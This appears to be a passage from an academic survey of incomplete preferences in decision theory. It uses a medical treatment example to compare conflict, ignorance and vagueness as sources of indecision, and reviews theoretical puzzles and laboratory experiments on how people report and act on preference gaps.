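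*Indecision Modeling* (2020) also assumes that each agent has one underlying utility function, and models the causes of indecision separately. This assumption suits a person who has a ranking but cannot always consult it. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists possible obstacles, such as options with indistinct properties, lack of time and the effort of computation. The assumption does not suit Sartre's student, at least if Sartre is right that the student had no ranking.

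### How much does "taste" cover?

In the models that separate beliefs from tastes, any of the three sources can produce a gap in tastes, since each could leave the patient undecided even if she knew all the probabilities. Ok and colleagues' distinction between "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes" therefore does not separate ignorance from conflict or vagueness.

Economists' measures of taste can be much narrower. Karni and Vierø measure the taste gap in sums of money because their comparison between people requires outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order, and everyone prefers more money to less. Their example of the two treatments does not meet this requirement, since people disagree about whether 20 years at 70 percent is better than 15 years at 90 percent. A patient with a perfectly definite attitude to financial risk would have a taste gap of zero on their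 measure but could still be undecided over a range of four years of life.

Gaps in beliefs can also come from vagueness. Suppose the insurer's policy pays $100 if "the illness returns", and it is vague whether mild symptoms would count. The patient is certain that she has a 30 percent chance of a clear relapse and a 20 percent chance of mild symptoms only. The probability that the policy pays is 0.3 if we draw the line strictly and 0.5 if we draw it loosely. If she prefers one option to another only when it is better wherever we draw the line, she cannot rank the policy against a known 45 percent chance of $100. Her belief gap is 0.2 wide, as it was for the patient who did not know how likely a relapse was, even though she is certain of the chance of each medical outcome.

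## Do the three sources call for different choices?

The patient with weights from 0.35 to 0.55 prefers neither treatment A (20 years at 70 percent quality of life) nor treatment B (15 years at 90 percent), whether the source is conflict, ignorance or vagueness. If she has to make a single choice between them, the source may make little difference, since she can often reasonably take either. It matters more when she makes several choices in a row, when chance determines which treatment she gets, or when she can do something other than choose.

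### Losing six months in two steps

On Monday, a clinic offers the patient A or B, and she chooses A. On Tuesday, before treatment begins, the clinic lets her reconsider, but B would now give her only 14.5 years at 90 percent quality. She switches to B. Neither choice goes against her preferences, because she has a gap between A and each version of B. But she ends up with 14.5 years when she could have had 15 at the same quality.

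At a weight of w on length, A scores 0.70 + 0.30w, the original B scores 0.90 − 0.15w and the shorter B scores 0.90 − 0.175w. Monday's choice needs a weight of at least 0.444, and Tuesday's needs one of at most 0.421:

| Weight on length | Monday: A over B | Tuesday: shorter B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.421 | Wrong | Right |
| Between 0.421 and 0.444 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Above 0.444 | Right | Wrong |

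Each choice is right at some of her weights, but every weight condemns at least one of them.

John Broome discusses a puzzle of this kind in Andersson and Herlitz's collection. In Broome's version, Sartre's student stays with his mother when he could have travelled to Britain fairly safely. The next day, after the safer route has closed, he sets off by a more dangerous one. Broome assumes that when the student has two options, he ought to choose one if and only if it is better than the other, and may choose either if neither is better.

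Broome concludes that if "better" is vague, the student has definitely done something wrong. On every sharpening, at least one of his choices was wrong. But neither choice was wrong on every sharpening, so there may be no answer to which one was wrong. Broome adds that one choice can be closer to being wrong than the other. In the patient's case, Monday's choice was wrong on 47 percent of her weights and Tuesday's on 64 percent. If B had offered 16.5 years on Monday and 16 on Tuesday, the figures would have been 92 percent and 25 percent, so Monday's choice would have been closer to being wrong.

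In a case of hard incommensurateness, it is definite that neither option is better, so both of the student's choices are definitely permissible and he has done nothing wrong. Broome thinks this result is wrong and blames the lack of gradation. The student should be more inclined to stay when the only way to leave is dangerous. But if the dangerous journey and a safer one are both in the hard zone, they stand in the same relation to staying, although the dangerous one is worse. Broome once suggested that the student's intention to stay might protect him, since it is irrational to abandon an intention without thinking about it. This protection is weak, because the student can reconsider and change his mind.

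Wlodek Rabinowicz offers another account of hard cases, on which one option is better than another when it is fitting to prefer it. In a typical hard case, a person may prefer either option, but her preferences must not form a cycle. The patient has to prefer 15 years at 90 percent to 14.5 years at 90 percent, so she may not also prefer A to the 15 years and the 14.5 years to A. If her choices reflected her preferences, her mistake was to have preferences that formed this cycle.

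Broome objects that Rabinowicz needs an independent reason to forbid cycles. One common argument is that cyclic preferences lead people to make trades that leave them worse off, but that is the kind of loss we are trying to explain. Rabinowicz also argues that to prefer an option is to favour it more strongly, and that strengths cannot form a cycle. In that case the patient never had cyclic preferences and must have changed her mind overnight, which people may rationally do. Rabinowicz's answer also does not cover a patient who picks without forming a preference on either day.

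If the patient is ignorant of her weight, one of her choices was certainly in fact a mistake, but both may have been reasonable. Suppose that on Monday she thought weights of 0.35 and 0.55 equally likely, which slightly favours A, and that overnight she learnt that her weight was 0.35. The shorter B now scores 0.839 and A scores 0.805, so she should switch. She loses six months because she chose before she knew her weight. If she learnt nothing overnight, she should keep A, which scores 0.835 on average, against 0.821 for the shorter B.

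Broome's verdict does not imply that the patient must keep A on Tuesday. In unpublished work, Elson argues that since the student ought not to make both choices and has irrevocably made the first, he ought not to make the second, and so must stay. Broome replies with a case in which both journeys are definitely better than staying. The student still ought not to refuse the safer journey and then take the dangerous one, but once he has refused the safer journey, he should obviously take the dangerous one. So a requirement not to make both of two choices can lapse once someone has made one of them.

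### Should a hard choice allow such losses?

In the same collection, Chang agrees that vagueness would make these losses a mistake, but sees this as a reason to think hard cases are not vague. In her example, someone chooses interior design over investment banking, then gives up design for a banking job identical to the first but without the year-end bonus. Chang calls this "normative leakage" and thinks it can be perfectly rational.

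She asks us to imagine a world in which one of any two options is always at least as good as the other. Our reasons would then settle whom we should marry and how many children we should have, unless the options were equally good. Hard choices let people determine the direction of their own lives, including changing direction when that involves a sacrifice. By committing herself to the lesser banking job, the designer may give herself a new reason that makes it the better choice for her.

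This is more convincing for the designer than for the patient. A designer who has come to care more about banking has a reason to accept worse terms than she once refused. A patient who picks A on Monday and the shorter B on Tuesday has not changed the direction of her life, and has gained nothing in return for the six months she lost. But Chang's theory permits the patient's switch too, because it allows people to drift into an option without committing themselves to it.

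Chang limits how much a person may lose by requiring the options to be on a par at each step. For the patient, B could shrink to about 12.6 years before A was better at every weight. But this does not limit the total loss over a series of choices. She could:

1. turn down 15 years at 90 percent for A
2. give up A for 13 years at 90 percent
3. give that up for 17 years at 70 percent
4. give that up for 11 years at 90 percent.

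She has a gap at every step, and she ends up four years worse off than if she had taken B at the start.

Repeating such choices can produce a money pump, a cycle of trades that keeps costing the agent money. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe one for an agent with gaps between A and B and between A and B+, a slightly improved B. She swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B+, swaps B+ for A and starts again. The upgrade is the only trade she prefers to make. Her gaps permit the other two swaps but do not require them, whereas someone with cyclic preferences would prefer every trade in the cycle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, accordingly note that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

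An agent might avoid the pump by making a plan and keeping to it, or by taking her past choices into account. For example, she could refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up. She would then keep B+, because swapping it for A would leave her with A and ten cents less than she started with. The same rule would stop the patient from switching on Tuesday. She should follow it if nothing has changed, but not if she has just learnt that her weight is 0.35.

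### A bonus in one of two envelopes

Some choices under uncertainty raise a different problem. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items, even when one is slightly improved. As Bales and colleagues present the puzzle, a coin toss determines which of two boxes gets item A and which gets item B. A second toss puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The chooser can see where the dollar is, but not which item is in which box.

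We can replace the boxes with envelopes containing vouchers for the patient's two treatments, and the dollar with an extra six months of life at the same quality:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right envelope | A plus six months | B plus six months |
| Left envelope | B | A |

However the coin lands, she has a gap between what is in the right envelope and what is in the left. But all her utility functions favour the right envelope. For any function v in her set, the difference in expected utility between the right and the left is

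½[v(A plus six months) − v(A)] + ½[v(B plus six months) − v(B)].

Both brackets are positive. The functions rank A and B differently, but each envelope is equally likely to contain either treatment, so this difference cancels out. At a weight of 0.35, the right envelope is worth 0.835 and the left 0.826. At 0.55, the values are 0.855 and 0.841.

Hare leans towards prospectism, a theory on which the patient must take the right envelope. On this theory, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on some complete ranking that preserves all her existing preferences. One argument that she must take the right envelope is that she knows of a reason to take it, the extra six months, and knows of no reason to take the left one instead. But Hare also sees a case for letting her take either. If she could look inside the envelopes, she would have no preference between them,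 and it seems permissible to defer to her better-informed self.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that it is permissible to take either option. In her example, a donor can fund either a school arts programme or 50 extra meals a day for homeless people, and she knows that the two are on a par. She has to deliver the cash in person. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but she cannot remember which is which. If she drives east, she can also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every value function favours driving east, but she knows that neither direction will lead to a better result, because adding so small a benefit to either programme would not make it better than the other.

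Schoenfield argues that if we are certain neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, we are not required to choose one over the other. Maximising expected value is only a means of getting what is valuable. A doctor who recommended spinach over kale, when everyone knew neither was healthier, would be making a demand that had nothing to do with health.

This argument does not apply to ignorance. If the donor thinks one programme may be better than the other, or that they may be equally good, then as far as she knows, the lift could be part of a better result. Schoenfield accepts that a plausible theory would then recommend taking the bonus. A patient who does not know her weight has an even simpler reason to take the right envelope, since she would still want it if she learnt her weight but not how the coin had landed.

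Schoenfield doubts that calling the comparison between the programmes vague would help. The donor would still know that neither direction led to a definitely better result, so it would be odd if she were definitely required to drive east. A supervaluationist can reply that, on each sharpening, one programme is better or they are equally good, so the donor is in the same position as someone who wants to reach the better charity but does not know which office is which. The case for the bonus therefore holds on every sharpening. To resist it, Schoenfield would need the stronger principle that the bonus is optional whenever neither direction leads to a definitely better result.

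Neither reply is available for a gap that comes purely from conflict, because there is no hidden or sharpened ranking to appeal to. Doody (2022), in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, treats ambivalence as a state of wanting, not a belief about the options' value. Doody regards Hare's puzzle as the basis of an impossibility result: no decision theory for ambivalent agents can satisfy all of a small group of individually plausible constraints.

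Bales and colleagues would let an ambivalent agent take either envelope. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an option if, in every state, its result is no worse than the results of the alternatives. They also criticise the argument that there is a reason to take the right envelope and none to take the left. They imagine someone who has lost everything in a house fire. A charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other, and adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, it also adds a suit to both boxes:

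| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit shop voucher, suit and dollar | Casual shop voucher and dollar |
| Left box | Casual shop voucher and suit | Suit shop voucher |

She would much prefer a suit with the casual voucher to anything else, so she should take the left box. But if we list her reasons separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one offers a dollar. Counting reasons separately would therefore lead her to the wrong box, because it ignores which things come together. Comparing the envelopes by expected utility avoids this objection because it values each combination as a whole.

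Bales and colleagues also complain that prospectism requires taking the bonus only when the odds are exactly even. The verdict in the patient's case depends on the odds too, but they need not be exactly even, because her set of weights is limited. All her functions rank the right envelope higher as long as the chance that it contains A is between about 0.36 and 0.60. If a die roll made that chance one in six, some of her functions would rank the left envelope higher, and she would have a gap between the envelopes.

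Francis and Gustafsson argue that even an agent with genuine gaps in her preferences must take the bonus. They first reject the appeal to her better-informed self, because she cannot simply adopt every attitude that she knows she would have with full information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets an improved prize or the ordinary version, and she can choose whether heads or tails brings the improvement. She knows that she will not be indifferent between the two bets once she learns how the coin landed, but she should be indifferent now.

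Their positive argument uses a third result that is worse than both A and B in every respect, such as no treatment at all. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | No treatment |
| Gamble 2 | No treatment | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | No treatment | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | No treatment |

Each gamble differs from the one before only in that a treatment and "no treatment" have swapped states. Treatment is clearly better than no treatment, so the swap involves no gap, and the patient should not care which equally likely state brings which result. She should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between the first and the last. Those two have the same result in state 3, so she can ignore that state. Otherwise they differ only in that A and B have swapped states, so she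 should not care about that swap either. The two envelopes would then be equally good without the bonus, and the bonus makes the right one better.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to give up transitivity, deny that the patient can ignore states in which two gambles have the same result, or say that it matters which state brings which result even when there are no gaps. The third option would undermine most reasoning about chances. The second is less extreme, and the principle it denies is closely related to the independence axiom, which Lederman rejects for other reasons.

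### Can a gamble be better than everything it might yield?

Lederman's axiom, negative dominance, forbids the patient to prefer a coin flip between A and B to treatment D (17 years at 79 percent), since she prefers neither A nor B to D. It allows her to prefer the right envelope to the left, because she prefers a possible result of the right envelope (A plus six months) to a possible result of the left (A).

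*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) illustrates the clash with independence through Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She would like more of either, and values each additional marble or matchstick as much as the last. She has no preference between keeping her collection and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping it and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She neither likes nor dislikes risk, so when a fair bet involves only marbles or only matchsticks, she is indifferent between taking it and keeping what she has.

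Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The argument then has four steps:

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping her collection and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between keeping it and an equal chance of all four results.
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, she prefers this gamble to keeping her collection.
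4. The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles, so an even chance of the two is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). By independence, the improved gamble is as good as a coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4).

Mira must therefore prefer this coin flip to keeping her collection, although she prefers neither of its possible results to keeping it. Lederman thinks this preference would have no basis. The coin flip yields one extra marble and one extra matchstick on average, but so does a very different gamble, a coin flip between gaining four of each and losing two of each.

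Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example about a job offer. A new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or let a coin flip decide between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the coin flip offers only $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and so is each extra day, it seems reasonable for her to prefer the definite package, even if she cannot rank it against either of the others. They think negative dominance gives too much weight to whether one result is better overall, and too little to the salary and holidays that make it better.

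The source of the gap affects how serious the clash between negative dominance and independence is. As we saw, it is less serious for a patient who is ignorant of her weight than for one whose values conflict. It is also less serious if "better" is vague, because each sharpening makes at least one of A and B better than D. At a weight of 0.35, B is better than D, and at 0.55, A is. Negative dominance therefore holds on every sharpening, although neither treatment is definitely better than D. Only a patient whose gap comes purely from conflict has to choose between the two principles. The job offer is some evidence for keeping independence, but anyone who shares Lederman's intuition about Mira will probably have the same intuition about the employee.

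### Information, delay, stipulation and coin tosses

The patient may be able to do something before she chooses, or let something else settle the choice. The table compares what each source implies, assuming that her gap comes from that source alone:

| Question | Ignorance | Conflict | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May she choose A over B, then a shorter B over A? | If she learnt something relevant in between | Disputed | No |
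| Must she take the envelope with the bonus? | Yes | Disputed | Yes, but disputed |
| Should she pay for information? | If it might change her choice and is worth the cost | No, unless it might change what she values | No |
| Should she delay? | If she expects to learn something | If she expects her values to settle | No |
| Should she stipulate an answer? | Only as a working guess | Disputed | Disputed |
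| May she toss a coin? | If her evidence favours neither treatment | Disputed | Disputed |

The entries on information are the least controversial, but they are not a reliable test of the source, because people also put effort into gathering information when they have no gap. Elson describes finding what seemed to be the best travel insurance policy, comparing more prices, and then buying that same policy. The extra search made him more confident that he was not wasting money. He would not examine every banana in a supermarket so carefully, because the benefit would be too small.

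Delay can help a patient whose values conflict, if she uses the time to work out what she cares about. But waiting carries the same risk as the choice on Monday. If she had made no decision that day and taken the shorter B on Tuesday, she would still have lost six months. A patient whose only problem is that "better" is vague has nothing to wait for, even if epistemicism is true.

Stipulating an answer has a practical advantage, because someone who adopts any single weight and keeps to it cannot lose six months in two steps. At 0.45 she chooses A on Monday and keeps it on Tuesday, and at 0.40 she chooses B on Monday. Chang thinks a defender of vagueness can prevent such losses in this way, by letting the patient choose any sharpening but not switch sharpenings between choices. Chang's objection about resolutional remainders still applies. She would rather a patient whose values conflict made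 a commitment, though Elson doubts that a commitment can create a reason. An ignorant patient should treat a stipulated weight as a guess and revise it when she learns more.

A coin toss between A and B is worth the average of the two at every weight, so the patient has a gap between tossing the coin and choosing either treatment directly. Her preferences therefore don't rule out a toss. Broome points out that a rational person can choose an option without thinking it better, unlike Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide. This suggests that a toss is acceptable under conflict or vagueness. But Chang lists only committing and drifting as responses to options on a par, while she explicitly allows a coin toss between equally good options. A toss can also seem callous when it is vague whether someone else will suffer, as in Williams's example of Alpha.

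The patient may not know which source explains the gap in her preferences, but she can sometimes act without finding out. Everyone in the dispute about the envelopes agrees that she may take the bonus, and they disagree only about whether she has to. Tuesday's offer is harder to decide on without knowing the source. If nothing has changed since Monday, refusing the shorter B avoids a pointless loss, but if she has learnt something overnight, she may need to accept it.

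## What have experiments found about the sources in people?

Most experiments on choice require participants to pick one of the options, so their choices do not show whether they prefer what they picked. A patient's signature on the form for treatment B has the same limitation. People who are asked whether they have a preference may answer carelessly if nothing depends on the answer. If the researcher offers to toss a coin for anyone who is undecided, people who like coin tosses have a reason to say they are undecided. Collecting more choices does not easily solve the problem either. Ribeiro (2025) reports in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that, without assuming completeness, it is computationally hard to test whether someone's choices fit a preference at all.

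### Bets on the word of the day

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2024) found a way to reward people for answering carefully without making them choose. They recruited more than 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main version of the experiment. Participants compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. They saw a list of 30 earlier words, ten of which were verbs.

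Each participant compared 25 bets with each of two reference bets. One reference bet paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was, and the other paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank one bet higher, rank the two equally or say that they did not know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each participant's preferences, leaving out the pairs that the participant said they could not rank. They based any bonus on that estimate instead of on a bet the participant had chosen. Participants therefore had a reason to report their actual preferences and no obvious reason to invent others.

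The two reference bets show how either beliefs or tastes could cause a gap. If p is the probability of a verb, the $14 bet pays 14 − 12p dollars on average and the $9 bet pays 9 + 2p, so the $14 bet has the higher average when p is below about 0.36. Someone who cares only about the average, but can say only that p is between 0.3 and 0.5, has a gap in beliefs. If someone else is certain that p is one third, the $14 bet pays her $10 on average and the $9 bet pays $9.67, but a cautious utility function, such as the logarithm of the payment, ranks the $9 bet higher. If she accepts both the average and the cautious function as ways of valuing the bets, she has a gap in tastes.

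In the main version, 39 percent of participants said at least once that they did not know how they ranked two bets. This answer came up in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. Participants who gave it did so for an average of 3.3 of their 50 pairs, though one person gave it for 17.

Afterwards, participants stated the probability of a verb and said whether they were certain of it. About 47 percent were uncertain, and the ranges they gave were 19 percentage points wide on average. Nielsen and Rigotti also ran a version with about 300 new participants, who learnt that the probability was exactly one third or exactly one half.

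| Participants | Share with at least one reported gap |
|---|---|
| Unsure of the probability | 43% |
| Sure of the probability | 36% |
| Told the probability | 37% |

Chance might explain the difference between 43 and 36 percent, and people with wider ranges were no more likely to report a gap. Telling people the probability reduced the share who were unsure of it from 47 to 11 percent, but hardly changed the share who reported gaps. It may have slightly reduced how often people reported them. Among people who thought the probability was about one half, those who were unsure left 3 percent of pairs unranked, compared with 2 percent for those who had been told. People who thought it was about one third showed no such difference.

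Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of these gaps come from tastes. Their best evidence is the version with known probabilities, since a person who knows the probability has no gap in beliefs. Participants' reports of their own certainty are weaker evidence. They were not paid to answer that question accurately, and someone who says she is certain of "one third" may never have considered whether she means 0.31 or 0.35.

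But a gap in tastes can come from any of the three sources. A participant may have been torn between a safe payment and a large one, not known how much it would bother her to get only $2, or had only a vague idea of which risks are worth taking. She may also have given up on the arithmetic. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that if gaps come from tastes, giving people information would be a waste. That is true of information about probabilities, but a person who does not know her own attitude to risk could still learn about it.

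The experiment is also weak evidence of how common gaps are in other choices. Nielsen and Rigotti picked pairs of bets that they expected to be hard to rank, so a different set would have produced a different rate. And choosing between bets worth less than $20 does not involve values as different as loyalty to one's mother and loyalty to France, which Sartre's student had to weigh.

### Did people report real gaps?

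Participants seem to have distinguished being unable to rank two bets from being indifferent between them. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a reference bet with itself, 93 percent ranked the two equally and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. The bets people could not rank against the reference bet also differed more from it than the bets they ranked equal to it. This makes sense if indifference is often a judgement that two bets are much the same.

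Another check is less informative. When someone could not rank a bet against the reference, Nielsen and Rigotti looked at how she compared the reference with improved bets, which paid at least as much as the original bet in both cases and more in one. When she had a strict preference, it was for the improved bet 87 percent of the time, as theories of incomplete preferences predict. But the figure was 89 percent when she had started from indifference. The check also leaves out the pairs she still could not rank after the improvement, which are what the small-improvement test is designed to detect.

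In another version with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti created ignorance deliberately by hiding some of the payments. In one pair, both bets paid $14 if the word was not a verb, but if it was, each paid its own unknown amount between $0 and $20. 36 percent said they did not know how they ranked the bets, and 51 percent ranked them equally. Many people therefore treat ignorance as a reason for indifference when nothing they know favours either option. When the payments were complicated formulas containing the unknown amounts, about half could not rank the bets.

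Everyone in the main version also had to choose between the same bets without the options of ranking them equally or declining to rank them. In 14 percent of the cases where people had stated a strict preference, they chose the other bet when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people are not aware of, which would mean that 98 percent of participants have incomplete preferences. They point out that reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants most often declined to rank.

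The 98 percent figure is weak evidence, because occasional mistakes would produce almost the same result. Someone who makes a mistake on one answer in ten will reverse at least one of 44 preferences about 99 percent of the time. People are also likely to make more mistakes about pairs that are hard to compare, whether or not their preferences have gaps. Unreliable answers could also explain reversals between choosing and valuing, like those in the beach clean-up experiment. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which the same people both chose between options and valued them. In 80 percent of comparisons, the safer option did better in the choices than in the valuations, which could be because answers in one of the tasks were less reliable.

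Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. They violated transitivity in 4.0 percent of forced choices, compared with 3.3 percent when they could express indifference or decline to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 29 percent of the violations in forced choice involved a pair that the person had ranked equally or declined to rank when she could. But so did 22 percent of the consistent choices, so incompleteness and indifference explain only a small part of the violations. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) also finds violations of completeness and transitivity together. The violations of transitivity are a problem for the models in earlier sections, because a preference that a set of utility functions represents under the unanimity rule is always transitive.

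### Tossing a coin

Other experimenters have let people hand the decision to chance. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered a prize of €15 for drawing a ball of the right colour from one of two urns. The first urn had a known proportion of winning balls, which fell from 100 percent to zero in five-point steps over 21 decisions. The proportion in the second urn was unknown and never changed. In each decision, participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them at no cost.

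A person with complete preferences should be indifferent in at most one of these decisions, because each step makes the first urn worse. Someone who can say only that the chance of winning from the second urn is between 33 and 47 percent cannot rank it against a known chance of 35, 40 or 45 percent, so she might leave all three decisions to the device. Her attitude to risk cannot explain this, since both urns offer the same prize.

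Cettolin and Riedl found that 48 percent of participants used the device at least twice. They then replaced the second urn with a sure payment of €7.50, so that beliefs could no longer cause a gap but attitudes to risk could. Only 10 percent used the device at least twice. In a third experiment, they raised the second urn's prize to €20. This should shift the range of 33 to 47 percent to higher known chances, roughly 44 to 63 percent for someone who values money in proportion to its amount. People did use the device more often at known chances of 55 and 60 percent than before. Each experiment had only 35 to 40 participants after Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who had made obviously bad choices. Including everyone gave similar results in the first experiment.

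The gaps Cettolin and Riedl found seem to come from beliefs, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's seem to come from tastes. The two results are compatible, because participants had different things to be undecided about. Cettolin and Riedl told participants nothing about the second urn's contents and gave both urns the same prizes. Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants a month of past words, and most of their bets offered a higher payment in one case in exchange for a lower one in the other. Neither experiment shows whether beliefs or tastes cause more gaps in ordinary life.

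The bigger problem is that people may like leaving a decision to chance. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate this from incompleteness. For about half of the original participants, repeated use of the device had conflicted with standard models of complete preferences. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. So only around a quarter of all participants clearly fitted incompleteness alone.

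*Ranges of Randomization*, by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, reports that the wish to randomise is widespread and goes well beyond options that are almost exactly equal. Nielsen and Rigotti say that 50 to 75 percent of people in that experiment randomised over a range of choices.

Qiu (2019), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, tries to measure how undecided people are by letting them choose the odds of receiving each of two payments. Participants could choose any chance of getting €20 in a month instead of an immediate payment of between €11 and €20. A large majority gave both payments some chance for at least two of the immediate amounts, and they gave the delayed €20 a smaller chance when the immediate payment was higher.

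Qiu explains this by supposing that a person has several utility functions and dislikes outcomes on which they disagree. Suppose the delayed payment is worth 1 on one function and 0 on another, the person weights the two equally, and an immediate payment is worth 0.4 on both. Under Qiu's illustrative formula, the person does best by giving the delayed payment a chance of about 41 percent, or about 85 percent if the immediate payment is worth 0.3. Mixing protects her from doing very badly on either function. But the formula gives every mixture a single value, so the preferences she acts on are complete. An observer who saw only her choices could not tell whether she was filling gaps in an incomplete preference or had a complete preference that favoured mixtures.

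### Paying to postpone

Charging people a fee to postpone a choice makes it easier to rule out indifference, because someone who is indifferent and expects to remain so gains nothing by waiting. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between lotteries, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Nielsen and Rigotti describe a similar experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people could choose a headset immediately or pay a little to decide at the end of the session. About 35 percent paid, and choices were more consistent than when people had to choose immediately.

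But people can also pay to delay a choice without having a gap in their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers one headset may hope to learn something that could change that preference. Similarly, the patient who preferred treatment A would have given up months of life to learn her weight first. A refusal to pay doesn't rule out a gap either, since a person whose values conflict may expect to be just as torn later.

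The share of people who appear undecided in these experiments depends heavily on what the experimenter lets them do, so no single figure from them measures how common incomplete preferences are. Nielsen and Rigotti report that when Cohen and colleagues let people say "I do not know" but then chose for them, about 10 percent showed indecision. When Cubitt and colleagues let people mark answers as unsure but still required an answer, 87 percent marked at least one as unsure.

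### Does conflict make people decline to choose?

In *Choice under Conflict*, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) varied conflict directly. They asked people to imagine a one-day sale of CD players, where they could buy a player or wait until they learnt more about the models.

| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at a bargain price | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and a better, dearer Aiwa, both at bargain prices | 27% | 27% | 46% |
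| Sony at a bargain price and an inferior Aiwa at full price | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a second attractive player made people less likely to buy anything, but adding an inferior one did not. This is hard to explain if people have a fixed ranking of buying each player and waiting, since anyone who would buy the Sony when it was the only bargain could still do so. Conflict between quality and price explains it well. Ignorance may also contribute, because people could wait and learn more instead of buying, and there is more to learn when either of two players might be the better buy. *When Conflict Induces the Expression of Incomplete Preferences* (Deparis and colleagues, 2012) also links conflict between criteria to people's willingness to say that they cannot rank two options.

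*Indecision Modeling* compares conflict with other explanations. Its participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. In a pilot study with 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could instead flip a coin, which they did in about 30 percent of cases.

Many people who would rather flip a coin than choose between two patients still seem to lean towards one of them. When people were forced to choose, the more popular patient in each pair won 83 percent of the choices. That patient would have won only 77 percent if those who preferred to flip a coin had chosen at random, splitting their choices equally between the two patients.

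The main study gave each participant 40 pairs and tested which of five explanations best predicted when that person would flip the coin. Of the 132 people who could flip it, 106 did so at least once.

| When the participant flips the coin | Number of people it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients are good candidates | 22 |
| One patient is far more deserving | 11 |
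| Both patients are poor candidates | 8 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect (conflict) | 0 |

A neural network fitted 30 of the other people best, though it doesn't explain their behavior, and simpler baseline models fitted the remaining six best. The conflict model was among the three best models for only 12 people.

This result counts against only an extreme kind of conflict. The model predicts a coin flip unless one patient is better on all three features by some margin, which is close to assuming that the person accepts every weight from 0 to 1. If the margin is zero and the features vary independently, one of two patients is better on all three only a quarter of the time. Someone torn between weights in a narrow range would be undecided mainly when the two patients were close in overall merit, so the first row of the table could include such people.

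Flipping a coin may also express a view about fairness. In one of the paper's examples, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most flipped a coin when they could. They may have thought that one drink was too trivial a reason to decide who gets a kidney. If so, their preferences had no gap, because they preferred flipping a coin to choosing either patient directly.

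People's answers to such questions also change over time. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and they changed them more often when they found the decision difficult. By Cailloux and Destercke's strict standard, an answer that keeps changing does not express a preference. But the changes could also come from occasional mistakes by people with stable preferences, or from real changes of mind. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites interviews as further evidence that people feel undecided when they answer such questions and can say so. Interviews could help distinguish these explanations for the changing answers, because people can describe what made a decision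 hard.

### Gaps in election results

Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that we can detect gaps in preferences without observing individual choices. Some people who choose an option may not prefer it, so the share who choose it is only an upper limit on the share who prefer it. To learn more, we need something that affects choices but not preferences.

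Their example is the order of names on a ballot, which varied between precincts in Ohio's 2018 elections. They estimate that in one race for the state's Supreme Court, Donnelly won 64.9 percent of the vote in Lorain County when listed second and 67.5 percent when listed first. His opponent, Baldwin, therefore won 32.5 percent when listed second. If the order did not affect anyone's preferences, at most 64.9 percent of these voters preferred Donnelly and at most 32.5 percent preferred Baldwin, so at least 2.6 percent preferred neither. In the other Supreme Court race, that minimum was 3.3 percent.

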